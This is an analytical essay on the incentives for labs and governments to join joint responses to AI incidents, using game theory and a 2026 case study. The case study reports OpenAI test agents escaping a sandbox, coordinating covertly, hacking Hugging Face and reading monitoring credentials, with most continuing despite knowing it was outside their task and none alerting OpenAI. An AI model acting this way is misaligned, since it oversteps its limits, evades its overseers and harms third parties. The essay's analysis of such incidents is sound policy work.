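# Why states and AI labs join or stay out of a joint response to a dangerous AI incident

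## What a joint response to an AI incident asks of those who join

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm because it is misused, malfunctions or acts outside its operators' control. A joint response is action that two or more states or labs take, at some sacrifice to themselves, to contain an incident or keep it from happening again. The labs that matter most are frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which develop the most capable AI models.

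Containing an AI incident can require several companies and governments to act at once, because the system's developer, the owner of the computers it runs on and the people it harms may be different parties in different countries. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face.

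The word "costly" matters in the definition because participants in a joint response give something up, and most of them would prefer that someone else did. The definition therefore excludes a lab that switches off its own broken chatbot, as well as ten governments that sign a statement of concern.

### What counts as an incident, and how bad it can get

Official definitions of an AI incident differ on whether to include near misses. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) reserves "incident" for actual harm and uses "hazard" for potential danger. The harms it lists are injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. For joint responses, a definition that includes near misses seems more useful, since it is often easiest to act before the harm occurs.

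*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) found that the EU's AI Act and SB 53, California's law on frontier models, in most cases impose a duty to report only after harm has occurred. A model's weights, for example, are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them and enough computers can run it. Under SB 53, the theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The lab would know about the theft long before it knew about any damage, and might never learn of the damage.

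Gomez and colleagues propose a different filter. Their flowchart uses eight criteria to sort incidents into those that need international coordination ("escalate"), those that call only for shared information or help ("alert") and those that need no international response ("discard"). Three kinds of event go straight to "escalate" even if no harm has followed: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of model weights, and loss of control by the developer. This follows the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report even a single case of smallpox. When the team tested the flowchart on ten incidents, it sorted five into "escalate", two into "alert" and three into "discard", including an alleged plot to use the poison ricin. The framework's designers picked and graded these ten cases themselves, so the results cannot show how often it would be right,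 but they do show that the sorting depends heavily on who holds which data. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, also make this a condition for any working threshold.

Degrees of severity are best worked out for one class of incident, loss of control. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, adopts the definition in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which covers cases where nobody controls an AI system any longer and people could get it back in hand only at extreme cost, or not at all. Where it is impossible, a response has nothing to work with, and only earlier preparation helps. The extremely costly cases fall into three classes, according to what it would be worth doing to stop them:

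- **Class 0.** Measures within a single data centre are enough, such as isolating the system or triggering an automatic kill switch.
- **Class 1.** The incident justifies real restrictions on infrastructure: shutting down computing clusters or whole cloud regions, or cutting parts of the network.
- **Class 2.** The incident justifies an emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure, including electricity, with collateral damage that would probably affect billions of people.

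These classes are useful for studying who joins because they state what participants would have to tolerate. Their weakness is that someone has to judge severity while the incident is still unfolding.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) grades events by the harm they cause. "Deviation" covers events that cause some harm but are fairly easy to contain, "Bounded" loss of control means great damage that people can still contain with difficulty, and "Strict" loss of control means permanent catastrophe such as human extinction. The line between Deviation and Bounded is about $1.4 billion of economic damage, a threshold the US government set in 2011 for cyberattacks on data, adjusted for inflation. The literature offered little basis for placing the line, because in the 130 works the team reviewed, only 12 passages described a loss of control concretely enough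 to estimate the economic damage, and the lowest estimate was roughly $30 billion.

An incident near the mild end of the scale happened in December 2025, when a coding agent at Amazon's cloud division, given a routine bug to fix, deleted the live system to rebuild it and the service went down for 13 hours. The company could deal with that alone. Outsiders become necessary when the organisation that started an incident cannot reach it or the means of stopping it, which can happen well below Class 2.

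### What participants may have to do

The possible contributions range from a phone call to a military strike. Labs, governments and cloud providers (the companies that rent out computing power) each control some of them.

| Act | Who controls it | Where that control stops |
|---|---|---|
| Report the incident | The lab, user or victim that notices it | Governments can require reports, but only of what somebody has noticed |
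| Share technical evidence | Labs hold the model and its logs; cloud providers hold traffic and billing records | Evidence may contain trade secrets, or a recipe for repeating the attack |
| Search one's own systems | Each organisation, for itself | Outsiders rarely have access |
| Withhold a model | The lab that owns it, or its government by order | Nobody can recall weights once copies are public |
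| Pause training | The lab, or its government by order | A pause binds no rival |
| Cut off computing power | Cloud providers and data-centre owners, or their governments by order | Machines abroad and privately owned hardware |
| Impose sanctions | Governments | Whatever the target can obtain elsewhere |
| Use force | Governments | Other states' sovereignty, and their ability to retaliate |

Even the modest acts at the top of the table need some organising. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends playbooks that set out each organisation's part. A company running a compromised AI application may have to disable it and coordinate with its provider, while the target of an attack needs guidance on tracing the attacker and dealing with the police. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) traces two agent incidents of that year partly to poor coordination among the responsible organisations. It proposes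 a common definition of a reportable incident, a preserved record of the evidence and agreed terms for giving independent investigators access to it. Both proposals help organisations that already want to cooperate but do little about those that would rather keep quiet.

Cloud providers have more power than the public debate suggests. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, interviewed 14 practitioners in security, intelligence and AI safety, and concluded that the most reliable place to detect a runaway agent is the traffic to the few cloud providers that run the most capable models. These companies could also refuse to serve the agent. But most of the organisations that now watch for AI dangers are not among these providers, and an agent running entirely on local hardware would leave far fewer traces for outsiders to find.

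The precedents for sanctions and force come from outside AI. The economist Scott Barrett describes a precedent for each in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). Under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty phasing out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, countries that stayed out faced the threat of trade restrictions. In 1990 the UN Security Council authorised "all necessary means" to remove Iraq from Kuwait, and a coalition led by the United States then went to war and drove Iraqi forces out.

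How long participants must keep emergency measures in place depends on the kind of incident. Gruetzemacher separates accidental loss of control, in which systems interact too fast or depend on each other too tightly, from adversarial loss of control, in which an AI system works against the people trying to stop it. An accident calls for a circuit breaker, like the automatic halts on stock exchanges, so that everyone can disconnect, find the fault and start again. An adversarial system could return as soon as the restrictions lift, even after it has been contained, so each measure has to stay in place until someone has verified that the threat is gone, and a government that agrees to this kind of shutdown does not know when it will end.

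### Free riding, the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

The benefit of a contained incident is largely a public good, which means that one person's enjoyment of it leaves no less for others and nobody can be excluded from it. If five countries stop a dangerous AI system from spreading, a sixth that did nothing is just as safe. It can free ride, or benefit from the joint response without contributing to it. Within a country, the state deals with free riders by taxing them. As Barrett points out, no world government can tax states, so any agreement between them has to be in each one's interest to keep.

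Suppose five actors face an incident, and each actor that joins the response loses 5 units but produces a benefit of 2 units for each of the five, itself included. An actor that joins alone loses 5 and gains 2, ending at −3. If all five join, each loses 5 and gains 10, ending at 5.

An actor that joins gains 2 from its own decision and loses 5, whatever the other four do, so it is always 3 better off staying out. If the other four join, for example, it gets 5 by joining and 8 by staying out. If all five reason this way, nobody joins and each gets 0, when each could have had 5. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each actor does best by staying out but all end up worse off than if all had joined. Trust does not help, because an actor that is certain the other four will join has as much reason to stay out as one that expects none of them to.

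Change the benefit and the problem changes. Joining still costs 5, but now everyone receives 10 if all five join, and nothing otherwise.

| How many of the other four join | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Each joiner gives 2 to everyone:* I join | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| I stay out | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| *Everyone gets 10 only if all five join:* I join | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 | 5 |
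| I stay out | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the all-or-nothing benefit, an actor that joins gains 5 if the other four also join and loses 5 if any of them stays out. An actor that stays out gets 0 and can't free-ride, because its absence destroys the benefit. Each actor therefore does best by joining if it expects all the others to join, and by staying out if it expects even one of them not to. This is an assurance game, in which everyone joining is stable and so is nobody joining. Which of the two happens depends on what the actors expect of each other. Joining is worthwhile only when the chance of all four others joining is above one half. If those four decide independently and are equally likely to join, each has to be about 84% likely to do so.

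Barrett argues that the eradication of smallpox was a real case of this kind, at least for countries with the means to take part. Once every other country had eliminated the disease, the last had a strong reason to do so too, because everyone could then stop vaccinating. Eradication still nearly failed, partly for lack of money. Climate policy may have the same structure if there is a threshold beyond which catastrophe follows. A large emitter that is confident enough others will cut their emissions would then have a selfish reason to cut its own, according to *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change*.

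A prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game are easy to confuse because joining alone loses in both. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported in the summer of 2026 that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework to pace AI development, and that signatories said no lab could risk slowing down by itself. That fits either game. The difference lies in what a lab would do if it knew all its rivals had slowed. In an assurance game it would slow too, so the labs mainly need reassurance about each other. In a prisoner's dilemma it would use the chance to pull ahead, so reassurance makes things worse and something has to change the payoffs.

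### Total effort, the weakest link and the best shot

Which game the actors are in depends a good deal on how their efforts combine. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, observed that economists had usually assumed efforts add up, and he described two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, everyone gets only as much of the good as the smallest contribution provides. Under the best-shot rule, everyone gets as much as the largest provides. Barrett later applied the distinction to problems between states. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates the three rules with a city's defences. The strength of a wall may depend on the total work of its builders, and the safety of the city may depend on the wall's lowest point or, if there are several walls, on the highest one.

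Defences against AI-enabled attacks depend roughly on the total effort of everyone who funds them. Every contribution to finding and repairing vulnerable software helps a little, whoever makes it, and each contributor is tempted to let others pay. In Varian's model, the actor with the most to gain relative to its cost does all the work while the others free ride. Likewise, in the five-actor example, an actor that gained 6 from its own contribution, instead of 2, would join whatever the others did, and the other four would still stay out.

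Keeping dangerous model weights secure depends on the weakest contributor. If five labs hold equally dangerous models, a thief only needs to steal from the least careful lab. Hirshleifer found that free riding does much less damage in such cases because nobody can rely on others' efforts. He thought this might explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when survival may depend on each person doing their duty. But Varian's results imply that no lab gains by being more careful than the least careful one, so any common level of care up to some maximum can persist, including none at all. When labs' security costs differ, adding more labs makes the system less reliable, because the lab with the highest costs sets the level for all. Cutting off computing power also seems to depend on the weakest contributor, at least when an AI system can copy itself to any provider that stays open.

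Finding a fix is a best-shot problem, because once one lab has worked out how to detect or disable a runaway agent, every other lab can use the method. Hirshleifer concluded that voluntary effort falls further short in such problems than in those where everyone's efforts add up. Barrett is more hopeful about cases where one country gains more than the whole cost, because that country will probably pay by itself. His example is the development of polio vaccines in the United States. A review of his later book *Why Cooperate?* (2007) adds the example of a missile system for deflecting asteroids, but notes that even then each capable state would prefer another to pay. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues point out in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that much AI safety research also makes models more capable, so a lab or state that finds the fix may not want its rivals to have it.

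One incident can contain all three problems at once, so the same lab may sensibly guard its weights, wait for someone else's fix and refuse to pay into a common fund. There are four competing views on who joins, or who should. The first is that actors join once enough others have. The second is that the most capable should contribute the most. The third is that reluctant actors will join only if they are paid to or penalised for staying out. The fourth is that staying out can be justified and is not always free riding.

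## What labs and governments did after the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Labs and governments reacted over the next five months, and we can compare what each said with what it gave up.

### The attack and the damage

OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had just released, and of a more capable model that it kept for internal research. It ran the tests in a sandbox, an environment sealed off from the internet, and had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do. OpenAI wrote in its technical report of 26 August that the models got around the isolation and attacked both Hugging Face and OpenAI's own research systems. The company did not intend this and attributed their behavior to their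 attempts to pass the tests.

On the same day, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published the findings of three outside investigators. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on the test independently. Basu's *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found one another and about 700 joined the attack. Agents often recognised that hacking real companies was not part of their task, but most of the agents that recognised this carried on. A handful considered alerting OpenAI, but none did.

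These numbers are rough because the investigators had six days, covered a small part of the episode and relied heavily on AI agents to read the logs. Those agents sometimes missed evidence or were confidently wrong.

The attack did limited damage. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also reached a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and a user's account at another service. Inside OpenAI, they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. The attack would therefore be a "Deviation", the mildest grade on the scale that Stix and colleagues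 proposed. People reacted strongly mainly because of what a more capable swarm might do.

The attack was stopped without a joint response, so labs and governments then focused on preventing another one. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion by itself, and reported it to law enforcement, days before OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own tests. OpenAI found the swarm of agents on 20 July and moved to shut it down. It could have acted much sooner, because an internal team had seen agents reaching the internet without permission in late May. When a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, on-call staff decided the test could continue. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, adds that Europe's rules may not cover the research model that OpenAI mainly blamed.

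### OpenAI's pauses and the other labs' disclosures

OpenAI was the first to curb its own work, as one would expect given that its agents had done the damage. It deactivated the research model, encrypted it and restricted its own researchers' access to it, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. In late July it paused part of its training for two weeks. The pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, for the latest models that OpenAI meant to deploy, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. This was a sensible place to start because OpenAI had found that its training sometimes rewarded agents for using unintended methods.

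The public heard about this pause only on 18 August, when the two weeks were probably over. Some of the largest planned training runs were still on hold, while smaller ones continued. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that the company did not reply when asked when the slowdown had begun. The late-July date comes from Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026), published in September. If labs are in an assurance game, the late announcement wasted much of the pause's value, because a pause can't reassure rivals who don't know about it.

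OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for the slowdown, the attack and early evidence that its next major model, Astra, might have "critical" hacking abilities. On 7 August the company had already paused some work on Astra because it could not rule out such abilities, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (2026). OpenAI's own safety policy commits it to pausing development at the critical level until it has better controls. The company may therefore have slowed down partly to meet a conditional commitment it had made before the attack. The delay to Astra was temporary, and by November the research group Epoch AI was publishing tests of a version called GPT-6.2 Astra.

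Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, presented the slowdown as a stopgap. He wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate on shared safety standards, but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime", according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026).

The new precautions failed on 20 September, when an agent that should have had no internet access managed to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI paused training a second time and stopped running its most capable models until it had strengthened its systems. By then, Kahn reports, it had acknowledged dozens of other incidents, some of which affected government websites in the United States and Australia. Transluce AI, an independent research firm, said it had found signs of another, in which an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September.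 OpenAI did not respond to questions about this.

Within weeks of the attack, Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during tests. Anthropic had reported four such cases by the end of September. These were less alarming than OpenAI's because the developers had given the models internet access, on purpose or by mistake, whereas OpenAI's agents had broken out of a closed test. Both companies volunteered this information while attention was on OpenAI. The coverage of these disclosures mentions no cases at Google or xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Those two companies may have had no incidents, not looked for any, or not disclosed what they found, and outsiders can't tell which.

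In August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an investigation into the attack, and attorneys general in other US states asked the company to preserve internal documents. These demands did not apply to OpenAI's competitors.

### From the employees' statement to the White House Accord

Collective declarations began on 28 July, when employees of the leading labs published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the petition for an international framework described earlier. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, but it does not ask any company to slow down. The policy analyst Peter Wildeford told Nolan that many of the signatories did not want a pause but wanted to be able to have one later, with a third party's support. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of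 OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, but the comments they added were personal and did not commit their employers. Another signatory, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he would like labs to start designing ways to coordinate even before the government got involved.

In late August more than 100 companies, including Anthropic and Google, signed an open letter that OpenAI helped organise. It warned that the world had only a "limited window" to prepare for more widespread and sophisticated AI-powered cyberattacks.

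The labs' leaders went further on 12 September. Amodei published an essay that morning arguing that labs must slow the rate at which they improve their models. The attack was one of his two reasons. In 6 to 12 months, he feared, a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought it a mistake to treat the attack as one company's failure, and wanted every frontier lab to "act as if" it had happened to them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

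1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each lab gives outside evaluators such as METR the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, whatever the others did.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.
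3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The steps become harder as more actors have to agree. Amodei also ranked possible agreements within the last step by difficulty, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). A ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the most feasible. It would be harder to agree on testing models before release, and harder still to agree on a speed limit for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build improved versions of themselves.

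Three rivals endorsed the essay within nine hours. Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after it appeared. Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind followed at 7 p.m., saying the direction was correct but the details needed work. Berkowitz (2026), who gives these times in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, noted that it remained to be seen whether they agreed on what oversight and "slow" meant. Of the three, only Altman is reported to have made a specific promise about his own company. He called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would admit them too. He also said OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before working on safety.

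David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic that night to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, their talk of pacing would prove to be a bid for favourable regulation or an election-season manoeuvre. Sacks was not neutral, but his test was fair, because an executive who calls for a slowdown that only a government can arrange gives up nothing until the government acts.

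What the companies signed at the White House on 29 September was much milder than Amodei's plan. Six of them joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new name for AI. The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that a company developing frontier models should have:

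- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack other systems
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of independent board members that oversees all this and receives the reports

The accord's point about hacking came after the disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and is the clearest sign of the July attack's influence on the accord. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to work out standards and best practices. But none of the accord's four layers limits how fast a company may develop its models or requires it to help when another company's model escapes. The auditors report to the board of the company they audit, so one signatory cannot directly check whether another is complying.

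The accord created no new regulatory requirements and set no penalty for companies that ignore it, though it left open the possibility of putting its measures into law later. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president also preferred working with the companies over regulating them. The administration chose this approach even though it had the power to compel companies. Earlier that summer, Nolan reports, it had used export controls to make Anthropic suspend two models for several weeks and had forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

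The signatories disagreed about what they had achieved. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

### Anthropic's delay and what it bought

Anthropic took its most costly step two months later. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (making models pursue the goals their developers intend). Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text and other data. Anthropic also paused the release of new frontier models to the general public until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before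 using each new frontier model for research that makes AI more capable. Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

By then, embedded evaluators had started work at Anthropic, as the company had promised in September. In the essay, Amodei also set out what he wanted from Congress: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators at every frontier lab, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and rules for pacing the frontier. He described Anthropic's measures as first steps towards following such a law voluntarily.

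Anthropic's six-week training delay probably did little to postpone dangerous capabilities. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that it would postpone them by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about 5 to 7% of the six weeks. The effect was always likely to be much shorter than the delay itself, because Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research and its rivals kept working. The estimate comes from a model of AI progress and could be well off, and it covers only the training delay, not the 14-day wait or the halt to new releases. But even if the true figure were ten times higher, the training delay would have postponed the danger by a month at most.

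Amodei's case for acting alone depends more on other labs following than on the days gained. He calls his strategy a "race to the top", in which one lab shows that a precaution is possible and competition for staff and customers pushes the others to copy it. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible, but he is describing his own company's success and gives no figures.

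Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that Anthropic can pull other labs towards higher safety standards but doubts that the bargain is a good one. Anthropic has to stay near the front to do this, which also draws the other labs into a faster race. He considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate, so he thinks the world would still be unsafe if every lab copied them.

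OpenAI's reply added little to what the company had already said. Altman had endorsed pacing in September, and Mowshowitz covers the company's position under the heading "OpenAI Also Wants to Pace".

### Endorsing, promising, acting alone and acting on shared terms

These events required very different things of the people involved, though news reports tended to treat them as one movement towards caution. An actor endorses a measure when it says publicly that the measure would be good. It makes a promise when it says what it will do itself. It acts alone when it gives something up on terms that it sets and can change at any time. Two or more actors operate on shared terms when they give something up under the same rules and each can check whether the others are complying.

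The table places each actor by what it had publicly done by early December 2026. A dash means that none of the reports named above mentions anything at that level.

| Actor | Endorsed | Promised | Did alone | Did on shared terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Letter on cyberattacks | The accord's controls | Disclosed incidents, admitted embedded evaluators, delayed pretraining, halted general release of new frontier models, set a 14-day wait | – |
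| OpenAI | Amodei's proposal, letter on cyberattacks | Embedded evaluators, the accord's controls | Withdrew its research model, paused training twice, slowed Astra, disclosed incidents | – |
| Google | Amodei's proposal (through Hassabis), letter on cyberattacks | The accord's controls | – | – |
| Meta | Employees' statement (its chief AI scientist, personally) | The accord's controls | Disclosed an incident | – |
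| xAI | Amodei's proposal (through Musk) | The accord's controls | – | – |
| Nvidia | – | The accord's controls | – | – |
| Leading Chinese labs | – | – | – | – |
| US federal government | Self-regulation by the labs | An incident hotline with China | – | – |
| US states | – | – | Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI, and others asked it to preserve documents | – |

The last column is empty. Among the labs' responses, the accord comes closest, because all six signatories accepted the same four layers of control. It would belong in that column if the companies put the controls in place and let each other or a common auditor confirm that they had. In September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and the hotline could also move to that column once both governments use it.

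Some of these placements are debatable. Disclosing an incident counts here as acting alone because it somewhat hurts a company's reputation, but it is a far smaller sacrifice than stopping a training run. A stricter definition would move Meta down to the level of Google and xAI. Google and xAI may also have tightened their security without announcing it.

The row for Chinese labs is based on the least evidence. In one sentence of an American news story about American companies, Berkowitz wrote in September that nobody in China was having the same kind of "we'd-better-stop moment". A Chinese lab that took precautions would have had little reason to tell Berkowitz. The statement fits the rest of the record, since no Chinese company signed the accord, which an American president had arranged with American firms.

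OpenAI paused twice and Anthropic once, at real sacrifice and without any assurance that their rivals would follow. This counts against the claim, which many of the petitioning employees made in July, that no lab can risk slowing down by itself. But all the pauses were partial, and the ones with a stated length were short. OpenAI also had its own reasons to pause. It could not safely run its own agents, and another escape would have exposed it to more investigations. OpenAI may therefore have been like the actor in the five-actor example that joins whatever the others do. If so, its pauses are weak evidence of what a lab would give up to contain someone else's incident. Anthropic's delay is better evidence of willingness to go first, because no incident forced it.

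### Other causes that were at work at the same time

The attack on Hugging Face may not have been the only cause of what followed, because AI was also improving unusually fast that summer. Amodei gave two reasons for wanting to slow down. The first was that AI had begun to help build its successors and progress had sped up drastically, and the second was the attack. The employees' statement is about the same danger as Amodei's first reason and doesn't mention Hugging Face. Both Amodei's case for slowing down and the employees' statement might have appeared in some form even if OpenAI's agents had stayed in their sandbox.

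The September endorsements also came during an election campaign, just after a researcher had left Anthropic with a dire warning about the threat that AI poses to humanity. With the midterm elections 51 days away, Berkowitz described legislators discovering that they could win support by cracking down on AI. He suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid restrictions written by others. Senator Bernie Sanders was already pushing for a forced pause. Executives who feared such a law had good reason to praise a milder plan, whether or not the attack had changed their minds.

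Anthropic's delay fits the electoral explanation less well, because it came four weeks after the vote. A political motive is still possible, because Amodei published his proposals for legislation in the same essay, and a company that already follows a rule can argue for it more convincingly. OpenAI faced other pressures. On the day of the White House signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the attacks. The company was also reportedly trying to raise at least $30 billion from private investors after postponing its share offering.

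The order of events is also poor evidence of whether the labs influenced one another. Musk, Altman and Hassabis all spoke within hours after Amodei did. Each may have been more willing to commit himself because the others had, or all four may have been reading the same news that week and Amodei happened to have an essay ready.

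## The view that actors join when enough others have joined

Three lab leaders endorsed Amodei's essay within nine hours in September 2026, which looked like the kind of bandwagon the sociologist Mark Granovetter had described nearly half a century earlier. On this view, whether an actor joins a response depends mainly on how many others already have. Each actor has a participation threshold, the share of others that must join before it will. A lab that would pause training whatever its rivals did has a threshold of 0, while one that would pause only after most of the industry had paused might have a threshold of 0.8.

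### How one person's threshold can decide the outcome

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, defined an actor's threshold as the point where the benefits of joining begin to exceed the costs. Others' participation matters because it changes those benefits and costs, not simply because actors imitate each other. A rioter joins a large crowd more readily than a small one because the police are less likely to catch him, and a teacher without tenure waits for more colleagues to strike before joining than a teacher with tenure does. For a lab, the main cost of pausing is losing ground to rivals that keep training, and that cost falls each time another rival pauses.

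Let F(x) be the share of actors whose threshold is at most x. If a share x(t) has joined by time t, then at the next step everyone whose threshold is at most x(t) will have joined:

x(t+1) = F(x(t))

Participation stops changing when it reaches a level where F(x) = x.

Granovetter's example is a crowd of 100 people in a square. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins, and there is one person at each threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1, and those two bring in the next, until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, nobody would follow the first rioter. Only one person would riot instead of 100, though the average threshold would have risen only from 49.5 to 49.51.

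Granovetter points out that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, even though the two crowds are almost identical. Labs' motives are similarly hard to infer from their actions. If one lab pauses and no rival follows, the rivals may be indifferent to the danger, or each may be waiting for one more lab to pause.

Granovetter also modelled a more ordinary crowd of 100 people, whose thresholds followed a bell curve with an average of 25, and varied only the spread around that average. With a standard deviation of up to about 12.2, no more than about six people riot, but just above that, nearly all of them do. The average threshold is the same, but a wider spread gives more people low thresholds, and once they riot, others follow. By the same logic, fewer labs may pause in an industry where every lab is moderately willing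 than in one with both enthusiasts and sceptics.

Luck also affects how many people join. Suppose that crowds of 100 form at random in a city where every threshold from 0 to 99% is equally common. About 37% of the crowds will contain nobody willing to start, and roughly another 14% will contain one person willing to start but nobody willing to join after just one other. So about half the crowds will produce at most one rioter, although they all come from the same population. There are only a handful of frontier labs, and whether even one of them is willing to act first may be largely a matter of chance.

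Actors also give more weight to some people than to others. In another of Granovetter's examples, a man with a threshold of 50% sees 48 out of 100 people rioting and stays out. If he counts his friends double, and 15 of his 20 friends are rioting, the count becomes 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and he joins. OpenAI presumably watches Anthropic more closely than it watches Nvidia, so it might join if Anthropic went first but not if Nvidia did.

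### Tipping points and critical mass

The economist Thomas Schelling developed similar models in the same years. He had studied how a neighbourhood can change suddenly after a few families leave, because each departure pushes the mix of residents past what another family will tolerate. According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, he saw the same pattern in applause, jaywalking, bank runs and attendance at faculty seminars, and his main finding was that the same group can settle at several different levels of participation.

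Granovetter's formula gives the point that divides them. Left alone, his bell-curve crowd with a standard deviation of 10 produces about one rioter. But if some event brings in 15 people at once, the formula gives 16 rioters at the next step, then 18, 24, 48 and 99. If the event brings in 14, and people go home when too few others are rioting, the riot shrinks back to about one. The smallest group of early joiners that can push the crowd past this tipping point, and so bring in the rest, is called a critical mass.

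In *A Theory of the Critical Mass* (1985), the sociologists Pamela Oliver, Gerald Marwell and Ruy Teixeira argue that the way a critical mass forms depends on how the benefits grow as contributions add up. When the first contributions achieve little and later ones achieve progressively more, starting is hard, but if a few committed actors contribute early anyway, each new contribution makes the next more worthwhile. When the first contributions produce most of the benefit, starting is easy, but others then have less reason to join.

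The threshold view applies only to some joint responses. Cutting off a runaway AI system's computing power is hard to start, because closing one provider does little while the others stay open. Searching for software flaws may be easy to start, since the first searchers will often find the worst flaws. In a prisoner's dilemma, no number of early joiners can set off a cascade, because each actor still does better by staying out.

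The economists Geoffrey Heal and Howard Kunreuther used the term "tipping set" for a group whose joining can lead everyone else to join. In one of their examples, an airline that screens its own passengers' bags is still exposed to bombs in bags transferred from airlines that don't, so screening protects it better when other airlines also screen. If the airlines that transfer the most bags start screening, the others may find it worth doing too. In *Tipping Climate Negotiations* (2011), Heal and Kunreuther argued that a small group of countries might tip the rest towards stronger climate policy in the same way. The argument holds only if each actor gains more from joining as others join, which is an empirical question for both climate policy and AI pauses.

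### Five labs and three outcomes

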